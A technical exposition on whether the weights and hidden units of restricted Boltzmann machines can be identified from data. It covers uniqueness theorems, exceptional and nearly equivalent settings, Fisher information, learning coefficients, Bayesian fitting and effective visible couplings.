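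An RBM with 21 visible and 10 hidden units has 241 parameters, while an unrestricted mixture with 1,024 classes has 22,527. RBMs are such a small subset of these mixtures that a theorem about generic mixtures might fail for every RBM. Oneto and Vannieuwenhoven rule this out by constructing one product of the required form whose Kruskal ranks are as large as possible. They build its entries from powers of prime numbers, using a different prime for each state of each hidden unit, so that no two classes can coincide. One example is enough because the Kruskal ranks fall short only where certain polynomials in the parameters are zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere.

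The criterion covers models with k ≤ (n − 1)/2 hidden units. It requires the three Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2·2ᵏ + 2. A group of g binary visible units has 2ᵍ joint states, so its Kruskal rank is at most the smaller of 2ᵍ and R = 2ᵏ. Two groups of k visible units contribute 2ᵏ each, and one more unit contributes the remaining 2. This takes 2k + 1 visible units, and no other grouping works with fewer.

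| Visible units (n) | Largest k with finitely many settings for a generic distribution | Largest k that Kruskal's criterion covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 92 | 4 |
| 20 | 49,931 | 9 |
| 784 | about 10²³³ | 391 |

Between the two limits, a generic distribution has finitely many settings, but this argument cannot show that they all contain the same units. The MNIST machine with 500 hidden units and the machine with n = 4 and k = 2 are both in this range. For the smaller machine, the argument must fail because an unrestricted mixture of four classes has 19 parameters for 15 free probabilities, so its classes are not unique. The RBM's weights could still be unique up to flips and renumbering, because an RBM allows only special mixtures.

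### Recovering the hidden units from the classes

Kruskal's theorem gives a set of 2ᵏ classes but not which hidden units are on in each. That information comes from a pattern in the classes. Within a class, the log-odds of visible unit j equal its bias plus its weights from the hidden units that are on. Suppose there are two hidden units, and the log-odds of the first visible unit in the four classes are −1, 0, 1 and 2, in no known order. The log-odds for "neither on" and "both on" must have the same sum as those for the two classes with one unit on, so −1 must be paired with 2, and 0 with 1.

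The classes with log-odds 0 and 1 differ in both hidden units. If we take the class with log-odds 0 as the one with neither unit on, the weights to this visible unit are 2 and −1, and the visible bias is 0. If we take the class with log-odds 2, the weights are −2 and −1 and the bias is 2, which describes the same machine with on and off swapped for one hidden unit. In general, any of the 2ᵏ classes can be the one with all units off, and there are then k! ways to number the k classes with exactly one unit on. Oneto and Vannieuwenhoven prove that, for generic parameters, no other arrangement fits.

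They state the result in terms of three symmetries, each with a counterpart in the RBM. Reordering the factors renumbers the hidden units, and exchanging the two terms within a factor flips the corresponding unit. The third symmetry multiplies one factor by a product distribution and divides another by it, which in an RBM moves part of the visible biases from one hidden unit's factor to another's. Montúfar writes the machine in a form where each factor has its own visible biases, and b is their sum. The usual parameters include only this sum, so the third symmetry adds no freedom to the weights.

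For k ≤ (n − 1)/2, an RBM with generic weights has exactly 2ᵏ·k! equivalent settings, all with the same units. An interpretation based on a unit's weights passes the invariance test in such a machine if it does not depend on the unit's number or on which state we call "on". The argument from non-identifiability does not apply to these machines if we know k and the exact distribution.

In practice nobody knows the distribution exactly. Oneto and Vannieuwenhoven turned their proof into an algorithm and tested it on inexact data in a 2025 revision. On random tables, it was reliable only when the relative error was below about one in ten thousand. They then generated data from non-binary RBMs with five visible variables of 11 to 15 states each and two hidden variables, one with four states and one with three. Even with a billion samples, the algorithm succeeded in only 17 of 25 runs, although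 it always succeeded when given the exact distribution. Success meant the recovered model reproduced the estimated distribution to within 0.2%, which does not guarantee that its weights were close to the true ones.

In the failed runs, the algorithm found classes that fitted the data well but did not arrange them correctly. Its designers intended it for exact distributions, so another method might need fewer samples. But the experiment shows that even when a uniqueness theorem holds for a model, a billion samples can be too few for a method based on its proof.

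### Machines with undetermined weights

Kruskal's criterion also helps in finding exceptions. It requires each of the three groups of visible units to have a Kruskal rank of at least 2, which means that no two classes may have the same distribution within a group. Two classes that differ only in the state of hidden unit i have the same distribution within any group to which that unit has no connection. Each hidden unit therefore needs a nonzero weight to at least one visible unit in every group, and so to at least three visible units in all. A machine that fails the criterion may still have unique weights, but several clear examples of non-unique weights involve hidden units with fewer than three connections.

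A hidden unit with no connections can have any bias without affecting the visible units. A hidden unit connected to only one visible unit just changes how often that visible unit is on, which the visible unit's own bias can also do. With 0/1 states, for example, adding a hidden unit with bias 0 and a single weight of 2 has the same effect as raising the visible bias by 1.43.

A hidden unit connected to two visible units only adds a coupling between them, apart from any effect on their biases. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.70) are therefore interchangeable in any machine with ±1 units where the hidden unit has no bias and no other connections, however many other units the machine has. This agrees with Gu's result that two indicators per latent variable are not enough for identifiability when the latent variables are independent, as they are in an RBM whose hidden units connect to separate pairs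 of visible units.

The effects of two hidden units can also cancel. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* gives an example with two visible units, no biases, and two hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1). When the visible units agree, the hidden units contribute factors of 2cosh(2) and 2cosh(0). When they disagree, the factors are swapped, so their product is the same and all four visible states are equally likely. Any weights of the form (a, b) and (−a, b) cancel in the same way. Yet the first hidden unit is on 98% of the time when both visible units are +1, and only 2% of the time when both are −1. An analyst who looked only at this behaviour might conclude that the unit represents a pattern in the data, although there is none.

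Another example in the paper shows that machines with different numbers of hidden units can produce the same distribution. With ±1 states and no biases again, one hidden unit with a weight of 1 to each of three visible units produces only pairwise couplings, each equal to 0.47. Three hidden units produce the same couplings if each connects to a different pair of visible units with weights of 0.80. The single hidden unit tends to follow the majority of the three visible units, while each of the three hidden units responds to one pair. If we know that there is only one hidden unit, its weights are unique up to a flip, but otherwise we cannot tell from the distribution which machine produced the data. The uniqueness theorem assumes that k, the number of hidden units, is known, just as Allman and colleagues assume that the number of classes is known.

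These examples explain an apparent contradiction. Cueto and colleagues describe the RBM as "identifiable in many cases", while *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* calls it information-theoretically impossible to learn the weights uniquely, and turns to the interactions among the visible units instead. Cueto and colleagues mean generic parameters for a given k, and their theorem shows only that the number of solutions is finite. The other paper requires a guarantee for every machine it considers, including the exceptional ones, so a few counterexamples rule out such a guarantee.

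Weights drawn at random would almost never be exceptional, but people may choose exceptional weights on purpose. The same paper notes that sparse RBMs, in which each hidden unit connects to only a few visible units, are desirable in practice because their dependencies are easier to interpret. Sparse weights can still be unique, since three connections per hidden unit can be enough. However, the data cannot determine the weights of a hidden unit with just two connections, even though such a unit looks especially easy to interpret.

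## Different weights that give almost the same distribution

Even where the uniqueness theorem applies, two machines with quite different hidden units may have distributions so similar that a realistic sample would not be enough to tell them apart. This happens when the weights are small, because binary hidden units then behave almost like Gaussian ones.

### The cost of rotating small weights

With ±1 units and no biases, the log-probability of a visible state x is, up to a constant, the sum of log cosh(Wᵢ·x) over the hidden units. For inputs smaller than π/2 in size,

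log cosh(t) = t²/2 − t⁴/12 + t⁶/45 − …

The quadratic terms add up to the same pairwise couplings that Gaussian hidden units produce, and rotating the hidden layer leaves these couplings unchanged. When the weights are small, the distribution depends mainly on these couplings. Gaussian units produce no further terms, and *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) notes that models with such units essentially reduce to a singular value decomposition.

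For binary units, the first term that a rotation changes is −Σᵢ(Wᵢ·x)⁴/12, so the log-probabilities change at fourth order in the weights. The KL divergence between two similar distributions grows with the square of the difference in log-probability, so the KL divergence here is of eighth order. If we halve all the weights, we need about 256 times as many samples to detect the same rotation.

Hidden biases make a rotation easier to detect. If a hidden unit has bias c, the expansion also contains a cubic term, −tanh(c)(1 − tanh²c)t³/3. A rotation that preserves the pairwise couplings then generally changes the log-probabilities at third order in the weights. The KL divergence between the original and rotated models is therefore sixth order, which is still small when the weights are small.

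### Two readings of the same four units

The earlier example with four visible units, two hidden units and no biases shows how little the distribution can change when the weights change. In setting A, the hidden units have weights (w, w, 0, 0) and (0, 0, w, w), which an analyst would read as "pair 1-2" and "pair 3-4". Rotating A by 45° gives setting B, with weights (w, w, w, w)/√2 and (−w, −w, w, w)/√2, which the analyst would read as "all four together" and "one pair against the other".

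The hidden units in the two machines also respond differently to the same visible state. With w = 0.3, if the first two visible units are +1 and the last two are −1, the hidden units are on with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23 in A, and 0.50 and 0.15 in B.

The 16 visible states fall into three groups, depending on whether units 1 and 2 agree and whether units 3 and 4 agree. All the states in a group have the same probability.

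| Visible states | Number of states | Unnormalised, A | Unnormalised, B | Probability of each, w = 0.3 (A / B) | Probability of each, w = 1 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs agree | 4 | cosh²(2w) | cosh(2√2w) | 7.36% / 7.25% | 15.60% / 11.18% |
| One pair agrees | 8 | cosh(2w) | cosh²(√2w) | 6.20% / 6.25% | 4.15% / 6.25% |
| Neither pair agrees | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.23% / 5.25% | 1.10% / 1.32% |

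At w = 0.3, the probability of each state differs between A and B by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The KL divergence from A to B is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats, compared with 0.064 nats at w = 1.

For very small w, the divergence is approximately (17/18)w⁸. The rotation lowers the coupling within each of the two pairs by 2w⁴/3 and introduces a four-way coupling of −w⁴. Because all the states are almost equally likely when w is this small, the divergence is about half the sum of the squares of these three changes.

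Suppose the data come from A and we have to choose between A and B. Each sample adds, on average, the KL divergence to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of A, with a variance of about twice the divergence. To choose correctly 95% of the time, we therefore need about 5.4/KL samples, where KL is the divergence.

| w | KL divergence from A to B (nats) | Samples needed to choose correctly 95% of the time |
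|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ | about 600 million |
| 0.3 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 126,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 0.064 | about 80 |

A weight of 0.3 is not especially small, since it corresponds to a weight of 1.2 in a machine with 0/1 units. The calculation also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the analyst knows that A and B are the only candidates. However, 80 samples are enough to tell them apart at w = 1, so the problem is serious only for some combinations of weights and sample size.

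This machine would not have unique weights even if we knew its distribution exactly. Aoyagi (2010), in *Stochastic Complexity and Generalization Error of a Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, writes the marginal distribution of a machine without biases as a sum of products of even numbers of visible units. With four visible units, the sum has seven free coefficients, but the machine has eight weights. A and B would be hard to separate even without this lack of uniqueness. If we add a fifth visible unit and change every weight and bias by a tiny random amount, the uniqueness theorem applies, and the new machine has just eight equivalent settings, all with the same two hidden units. Since the random changes can be as small as we like, the analyst still needs about 126,000 samples to rule out B.

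### Directions that the data barely constrain

The Fisher information matrix F extends this comparison from two settings to all small changes of the parameters. Its entry for parameters a and b is the average, over visible states, of ∂log p/∂a · ∂log p/∂b. If we change the parameters by a small vector δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately ½δᵀFδ. Rule, Sorbaro and Hennig (2020), in *Optimal Encoding in Stochastic Latent-Variable Models*, describe the matrix as the infinitesimal equivalent of the KL divergence. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue measures how fast the distribution changes in that direction. With N samples, the standard error along an eigenvector is about 1/√(N × eigenvalue), so the data hardly constrain a direction whose eigenvalue is close to zero.

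For setting A with w = 0.3, the eight eigenvalues are 0.34, 0.14 (four times) and 0 (three times). Two of the zeros come from the freedom that any hidden unit with just two connections has. The third corresponds to the rotation towards B. Turning A by an angle θ changes the log-probabilities roughly in proportion to sin²(2θ), which has zero slope at θ = 0, so the KL divergence grows with the fourth power of a small angle instead of the square.

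Halfway to B, at 22.5°, the information about the rotation is no longer zero, but it is only 0.001 for a change of unit length in the weights. If the true machine is at this halfway point and we know everything about it except the angle, the formula gives a standard error of 44° with 5,000 samples. A difference of 45° is enough to change the reading from "pair 1-2" to "all four together". With a million samples, the standard error would be about 3°.

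Many models with a large number of parameters have eigenvalues like these. *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) calls the well-determined directions stiff and the others sloppy. It reports that in a broad range of models, including sixteen from systems biology, the eigenvalues span many powers of ten, and many sloppy directions are a thousand times less well determined than the stiffest. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the parameters of such models can vary by many orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit or on predictions for new data. It finds a similar pattern in deep networks.

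In *The information theory of developmental pruning*, Scholl, Rule and Hennig (2021) computed the full matrix for an RBM with 13 visible and 70 hidden units, trained on small patches of natural images. The largest eigenvalue was 23.97 and the second largest was only 1.60. Most of the matrix was close to zero, and the important weights were concentrated on a few hidden units.

However, their matrix describes the joint distribution of the visible and hidden units, and the data contain only the visible ones. The joint information in any direction equals the visible information plus the average information that the hidden states would add if we could observe them. A direction with little joint information therefore has little visible information. But moving in that direction also hardly changes how the hidden units behave, so it gives no reason to doubt their interpretation.

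The dangerous directions are those with a lot of joint information and little visible information. For example, when setting A is rotated at w = 0.3, the visible information about the rotation is zero, but the joint information is 0.92, so anyone who could record the hidden units would soon notice it. The joint matrix is easy to estimate from the activity of the units, but it is not enough to detect this problem.

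Scholl and colleagues' pruning experiment gives more direct evidence of near-equivalence. They started with a network of 70 hidden units and 910 weights, removed half of the remaining weights in each of three rounds, and retrained the network after each round. An average of 10 hidden units still had connections when they removed the weights with the least Fisher information, compared with 32 when they removed the smallest weights. After retraining, both kinds of network matched the data about as well as the original, so the fit left even the number of hidden units largely undetermined.

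### The learning coefficient

A zero eigenvalue shows that the KL divergence has no quadratic term in some direction, but not how many parameter settings fit almost equally well. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, treats this problem with algebraic geometry, in what is now called singular learning theory. The theory starts from the free energy, which measures how well a model fits on average over its prior. We divide the likelihood of the data under each parameter setting by their likelihood under the true distribution, average this ratio over the prior, and take minus the logarithm. If the model contains the true distribution, the expected free energy for N samples is

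λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a bounded term.

The number λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer.

In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2. The average over the prior comes mostly from parameter settings whose KL divergence from the truth is at most about 1/N. If the divergence is quadratic in all d directions, these settings fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√N. Its volume is therefore proportional to N^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of the volume is (d/2) log N plus a constant. In a singular model, the divergence is flatter than quadratic in some directions, so the volume of these settings shrinks more slowly as N grows, and λ is less than d/2.

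Aoyagi's simplest example has two visible units and one hidden unit, with ±1 states and no biases. If the weights are a₁ and a₂, the probability of a visible state is

p(x) = (1 + x₁x₂ tanh a₁ tanh a₂)/4.

Suppose the two visible units are independent in the true distribution. The model then matches it exactly whenever a₁ = 0 or a₂ = 0. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin, instead of a single point.

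With t₁ = tanh a₁ and t₂ = tanh a₂, the KL divergence from the true distribution is about (t₁t₂)²/2. For N = 10,000 samples, this divergence is at most 1/N over 7.4% of the square of possible values of (t₁, t₂). If the divergence were (t₁² + t₂²)/2, as in an ordinary model, the figure would be only 0.016%.

λ and m come from the zeta function, which is the KL divergence raised to the power z and then integrated over the prior. Its largest pole is at z = −λ, and m is the order of that pole. Here the integral of |t₁t₂|²ᶻ over the square is (2/(2z + 1))², which has a double pole at z = −½. So m is 2 and λ is ½, which is less than half the number of parameters, 1.

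In *Singularities in complete bipartite graph-type Boltzmann machines*, Yamazaki and Watanabe (2005) derived upper bounds showing that RBMs have smaller generalisation errors than ordinary models. The generalisation error is the expected KL divergence from the truth to the fitted model's predictions, and for large N it is approximately λ/N in a Bayesian fit. Aoyagi then found exact values of λ for some cases. In a machine without biases whose true weights are all zero, λ is nk/4 if there are more visible than hidden units, which is half the ordinary value of nk/2.

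Aoyagi's *Learning Coefficient in Bayesian Estimation of Restricted Boltzmann Machine* extends the results to machines with biases. When the true weights are zero, λ is n/2 + nk/4 if n is greater than k, and lies between n/2 + n(n − 1)/4 and n/2 + nk/4 if n is at most k. For a single hidden unit, the paper also gives exact values when some true weights are nonzero.

| Visible and hidden units | True weights | λ | Half the number of parameters |
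|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2, no biases | all zero | 2 | 4 |
| 10 and 1 | all zero | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 and 1 | one or two nonzero | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 and 1 | three or more nonzero | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 and 4 | all zero | between 5 and 6 | 12 |
| 784 and 500 | all zero | 98,392 | 196,642 |

The rows for one hidden unit are consistent with the earlier finding that its weights are not unique if it has fewer than three connections. With three or more, λ is half the number of parameters, as in an ordinary model.

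The largest reductions in the table occur in the extreme case where the true weights are all zero. When some but not all hidden units are needed, Aoyagi proves only bounds for most machines. Without biases, and with more visible units than unneeded hidden units, each unneeded hidden unit adds at most n/4 to λ and each needed one at most n/2. Exact values remain hard to find for other networks too. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still gives bounds, and notes that each model generally requires its own mathematical analysis.

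A model with a low λ generalises better than its number of parameters suggests. Its hidden units are harder to interpret if the many parameter settings that fit well have different hidden units. We cannot tell whether they do from λ alone, because a hidden unit with no connections, which represents no feature, also lowers λ.

The coefficient also affects the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after taking the data into account. *Patterning* (2026) describes a local version of λ as a measure of a solution's complexity that determines how posterior probability is divided among solutions that fit equally well. The posterior mass near a solution is roughly proportional to N^(−λ), so if two solutions fit equally well but their local coefficients differ by 1, the one with the lower coefficient has about N times as much mass near it.

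### What a Bayesian fit can show

Training a Boltzmann machine once gives one set of weights, with no sign that other weights would fit equally well. A Bayesian fit instead gives a distribution over weights. When the data poorly constrain some directions in weight space, this distribution has long ridges, and a hidden unit's interpretation can change along a ridge.

In the four-unit example, suppose that A is the true setting, w = 0.3 and the prior gives equal density to all rotations of the weights. With 5,000 samples, the average log-likelihood ratio between A and B is 0.21 nats. The posterior density at A is then typically about 1.2 times the density at B, so the analyst should be almost undecided between "pair 1-2" and "all four together". With 100,000 samples, it typically takes a rotation of 22° for the posterior density to fall by a factor of e. With a million samples, the angle is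 11.5°. Ten times as much data therefore makes the posterior about half as wide, whereas in an ordinary model it would make the posterior about a third as wide.

The choice of prior may therefore determine the interpretation. A normal prior with the same variance for every weight depends only on the sum of squared weights, which is 4w² in both A and B, so it favours neither. A Laplace prior penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 4w in A and 5.7w in B. With a scale of 0.25, it favours A by 2.0 nats, about nine times as much as 5,000 samples from A would on average. It would favour A just as strongly if the samples came from B. An analyst with good reason to expect sparse weights can defend using the Laplace prior, but the evidence for "pair 1-2" then comes mostly from the prior.

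Flipping the signs of hidden units or renumbering them also makes posterior averages of the weights misleading. With ±1 units and a prior symmetric around zero, every setting of the weights has a flipped copy with the same posterior density, so the posterior mean of every weight is exactly zero, however much data we have. Before averaging, the analyst has to match the hidden units across posterior samples and choose a sign for each. Only the variation that remains after this matching counts as uncertainty about what the units respond to.

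Kaplan, Nordman and Vardeman (2018), in *Properties and Bayesian fitting of restricted Boltzmann machines*, warn that "dramatically different parameter settings" can produce the same RBM, even when no symmetry relates the settings. Their example machine has four visible and four hidden ±1 units. It has 24 parameters, but the distribution over its visible units has only 15 free probabilities, so a continuum of settings must give the same distribution. They compared three Bayesian methods for fitting this machine to 5,000 samples generated from known parameters. The most accurate method used normal priors, cut off at three standard deviations, and summed out the hidden units instead of sampling their states.

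Kaplan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a fit with normal priors to maximum likelihood. With enough hidden units, maximum likelihood reproduces the frequencies in the sample, including the noise. And if some visible state never occurs in the sample, some of the parameters grow without limit as the fitted probability of that state approaches zero. The hidden units may then look almost deterministic only because the sample missed a state. The normal priors kept the parameters small, and the fit came closer to the true probabilities than the sample frequencies did.

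They report their results as posterior distributions for the probabilities of the 16 visible states. This is sensible because equivalent settings give the same probabilities, but recovering those probabilities well does not mean recovering the hidden units. None of the true weights in the test was larger than 0.009 in size, so the couplings between the visible units were all below 0.001. With 5,000 samples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.014, so the data could not have shown that the hidden units were connected to anything.

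The data could not have ruled out much stronger connections either. Suppose each hidden unit connects to a different visible unit with a weight of 0.25, which is one standard deviation of the prior. A hidden unit with a single connection adds no coupling between visible units, so with adjusted visible biases this machine fits practically as well as the true one. An analyst who found these weights might report that each hidden unit tracks one visible unit, even though the hidden units in the true machine respond to almost nothing. The learning coefficient for a machine of this size is low, between 5 and 6 when the true weights are exactly zero, because there are so many such alternatives.

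The best method is also the hardest to scale, because it sums over all the states. This was barely feasible even for this tiny machine, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units. In 1,000 steps of the sampling algorithm, the method gave the equivalent of 305 to 1,229 independent draws for the 16 probabilities, compared with only 65 to 133 for a version that also sampled the hidden states.

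Retraining the model many times is a less demanding way to look for alternative weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning of Amino Acid Patterns in Proteins* does this for RBMs trained on short stretches of protein sequences, and groups similar hidden units from different runs. For α-helices, a common shape in proteins, almost all runs produced the same hidden units when the machine had three or fewer. For β-sheets, the limit was two. In larger machines, hidden units no longer matched one-to-one between runs.

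If training runs disagree, that is a clear reason not to interpret the units of a single run. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence in favor of interpreting them, because settings that training never reaches may fit equally well. Only comparing the fits can show whether they do.

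## What can be read reliably from a trained Boltzmann machine

Two machines with the same distribution over the visible units can have quite different hidden units, but the visible units must depend on one another in the same way in both. Effective couplings describe this dependence. They are the interactions among visible units that remain after we sum over the hidden states, and the distribution determines all of them.

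### From hidden units to couplings

With ±1 states and finite weights, there is exactly one way to write the log-probability of a visible state in the form

log p(x) = constant + Σ Jⱼxⱼ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ Jᵢⱼₗxᵢxⱼxₗ + …,

with one coefficient for every group of visible units. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients, as many as there are free probabilities. To find a group's coefficient, we multiply log p(x) by the states of the units in the group and average over all 2ⁿ visible states.

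The simplest case is a hidden unit with no bias and with weights w₁ and w₂ to two visible units. Summing over its states gives the factor 2cosh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which is 2cosh(w₁ + w₂) when the visible units agree and 2cosh(w₁ − w₂) when they disagree. A coupling J between the visible units contributes exp(J) and exp(−J) in the same two cases. The ratios match if

J = ½ log[cosh(w₁ + w₂)/cosh(w₁ − w₂)],

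or equivalently tanh J = tanh w₁ · tanh w₂. For small weights J is close to w₁w₂, and it is always smaller in size than either weight. Weights of (1, 1) give a coupling of 0.66. If the hidden unit also has a bias of 2, the same weights give only 0.16, because the unit is then almost always on unless both visible units are −1.

The log-probability is a sum over hidden units, so their contributions to each coupling add up. A hidden unit with d connections can contribute to couplings among up to d visible units. For example, a hidden unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of 1 to each of three visible units adds 0.41 to each pair coupling and −0.25 to the three-way coupling.

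A pair coupling has a fairly direct meaning in terms of a log ratio. With all the other visible units fixed, this is the log of p(both +1)·p(both −1) divided by the product of the two probabilities in which the pair disagree. In the ±1 convention, the coupling is one quarter of the average log ratio over all settings of the other units. In the 0/1 convention, it is the log ratio at one setting, with every other visible unit off. For images of digits, that means comparing images with at most two white pixels, which no training set of digits contains. The ±1 average is less odd, but most of the settings it covers look like noise. So although the exact distribution fixes the couplings, a finite sample may contain little information about the states on which they depend.

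*Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) shows the effect in RBMs trained on samples from known 0/1 models, the simplest of which have biases but no interactions. The trained machines recovered biases close to zero but not those further from zero, where higher-order couplings that the true model lacks compensated for the error.

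### Which couplings an RBM can have, and which we can learn

Bresler, Koehler and Moitra prove in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* that any binary model with interactions up to order d is the marginal distribution of some RBM whose hidden units have at most d connections each. The converse was already known, so limiting the number of connections per hidden unit restricts only the order of the interactions.

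Their proof first uses hidden units to match the highest-order interactions. This also produces unwanted lower-order interactions, and the proof then repeats the procedure one order down. Suppose we want three visible units to have a three-way coupling of −0.25 and no other couplings. The hidden unit with a bias of 1 and three weights of 1 supplies the three-way coupling, but also adds 0.41 to each pair. Three more hidden units, each with weights of 0.73 and −0.73 to one pair, cancel the pair couplings. Visible biases of −0.41 cancel the remaining single-unit terms.

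Three of these four hidden units only cancel side effects of the first. Every pair of visible units is exactly uncorrelated in the distribution, although each of these three hidden units, taken individually, seems to represent a pair that tends to disagree. The only regularity is that the product of the three visible units' states is −1 in 62% of cases, which is immediately apparent from the couplings but not from the hidden units.

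This kind of hidden regularity also makes learning hard. In a problem called sparse parity with noise, each example consists of n random bits and a label. The label records whether an odd number of k particular bits are on, but noise sometimes reverses it. The task is to find the k bits. No smaller group of bits gives any information about the label. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of 10. Computer scientists generally assume that no algorithm can do much better than a search whose running time grows as n to a power proportional to k.

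Bresler and his co-authors show that, if that assumption holds, the time needed to learn an RBM grows in the same way with the number of connections per hidden unit. This is true even for RBMs with a constant number of hidden units. It is also true when the goal is only a usable formula for the visible distribution, accurate to within a total variation distance of 1/3, rather than the weights.

If all weights and biases are non-negative, hidden units cannot cancel one another's effects, as the two units in the earlier example do. To find which visible units share a hidden unit with visible unit i, the algorithm looks for a set of visible units that raises the average of xᵢ as much as possible when they are all +1. Correlations alone can mislead, because the unit most correlated with i may be far away in the network. But adding the most influential unit at each step works well, because a given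 unit raises the average by less when more units are already in the set. Any set that comes close enough to the maximum contains all the units that share a hidden unit with i.

If the number of connections per unit is bounded and the connections are neither too weak nor too strong, the running time grows only a little faster than n², and the number of samples grows as log n. But the algorithm still learns the couplings and not the hidden units. No algorithm could distinguish the two equivalent machines described earlier, one with a single majority unit and the other with three units that each respond to a pair, even though both have only positive weights.

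### Comparing trained machines by their couplings

Averaging exactly over all 2ⁿ visible states is infeasible for a machine of realistic size. But a hidden unit's contribution to a pair coupling depends on the other visible units only through their total input to that hidden unit. If many weights of similar size contribute to this input, it is approximately normal, and the average reduces to a one-dimensional integral. The approximation is poor when a few large weights dominate, but direct summation is feasible for a unit with very few connections.

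In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025) use formulas of this kind from Decelle, Seoane and co-authors and describe them as more accurate than earlier proposals. Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane (2025) study interactions among more than two variables in *Inferring Higher-Order Couplings with Neural Networks*.

Díaz-Faloh and Mulet's experiment shows why couplings are a better basis for comparison than weights. They trained RBMs with 400 hidden units on MNIST digits, then removed the smallest remaining weights from some of the trained networks and retrained those networks. For comparison, they trained other networks from scratch with the same proportion of weights missing. They used 15 copies of each kind, with different starting weights and a different order of the data.

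Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, placed the weight matrices of the networks trained from scratch in a separate cluster. The cluster disappeared when these networks had their missing weights in the same positions as the retrained networks, so the analysis had mostly detected where weights were missing. The clustering therefore does not show that retrained networks stay close to their earlier solutions.

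The pair couplings, however, still differed between retrained networks and those trained from scratch, even with the zeros in the same positions, although the separation was less pronounced. Since equivalent machines have identical couplings, the networks differed in what they had learned about the digits, not just in how their hidden units expressed it. This also fits another result, that the retrained networks produced good digits at first but deteriorated sooner when more weights were removed.

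### How training makes hidden units different

Couplings can be compared reliably, but there are many of them, and people usually train an RBM hoping its hidden units will give a shorter description. Whether those units can be trusted depends partly on how they come to differ from one another during training.

Consider ±1 units without biases, and let C be the matrix of average products xᵢxⱼ in the data. Training normally starts from small random weights. The average state of hidden unit i is then close to Wᵢ·x, and the machine's own visible units are nearly independent. The learning rule compares the products of hidden and visible states under the data with those under the model, so it becomes approximately

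dW/dt = WC − W.

The weights therefore grow as exp((λ − 1)t) along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ. If the two largest eigenvalues are 3 and 2, the weights along the first eigenvector grow a thousandfold in the time those along the second grow 32-fold. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, analyse this process by splitting the weight matrix into separate modes with a singular value decomposition. The first modes to grow follow the main directions of variation in the data, and the modes begin to interact only later.

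Early in training, the weights of every hidden unit move toward the same directions and, as with Gaussian units, no particular set of axes fits the data better than another. The higher-order terms that distinguish one rotation of binary units from another matter only once the weights have grown. *Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) describes the rotational symmetry of random starting weights and how training breaks it.

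We should therefore expect the directions the hidden layer covers as a whole to be more reliable than the individual units. Díaz-Faloh and Mulet's results offer some support for this. When they plotted their networks' eigenvalues in descending order, the curves for all levels of sparsity crossed at about the 62nd eigenvalue. They suggest that the top 62 modes, out of a possible 400, may be the minimum needed to generate digits.

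Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, study how two hidden units separate as the amount of data grows. They generate samples from known weights and infer the weights from the samples. Every weight is either β/√n or −β/√n. The overlap q is the product of the signs of the two hidden units' weights, averaged over the visible units. When q = 0.3, the signs agree for 65% of the visible units.

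Below a certain number of samples, the inferred weights are no better than guesses. The theory puts this threshold at

n·β⁻⁴ / (1 + q·tanh(β²q) + |tanh(β²q) + q|).

For n = 200 and β = 1, detecting the two units takes 200 samples if they are unrelated, 119 if q = 0.3 and 67 if q = 0.8. Simulations of this size agreed with the theory. Similar units are easier to detect because they reinforce each other's effect on the data, but they are not easier to tell apart.

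Just above the threshold, the two inferred units are alike because they capture only what the true units have in common. With more data they begin to differ, but the data do not yet favour either way of matching them to the true units. Each inferred unit comes to match one true unit only after a further transition, and which one it matches is arbitrary. An analyst with too few samples could therefore find a clear, reproducible pattern in a hidden unit that is a blend of two features.

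The model makes the task easier because the learner knows that there are two hidden units and that all weights have the same known size. Rotating the weights would usually change their sizes, so this knowledge rules out most of the rotated alternatives that cause trouble with real-valued weights. This is part of the reason the hidden units can be trusted here when there are enough data.

### A feature whose position is an accident

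Data can also have a symmetry of their own. Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues (2020), in *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, arranged 100 visible units in a ring and coupled each to its neighbours with equal strength, so that no position on the ring was special. The correlation between units was 0.76 for neighbours and fell by a factor of e about every 3.7 positions. They drew 10,000 samples and trained an RBM with one hidden unit on them.

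After 100 passes through the data, the unit's weights formed a single peak near position 68 rather than spreading evenly around the ring. The peak resembled the response of a place cell, a neuron that fires when an animal is in a certain location. The position of the peak, but not its width, depended on the random starting weights and perhaps on small irregularities in the sample. In 25 runs at each of several coupling strengths, the average width increased linearly with the distance over which the visible units were correlated.

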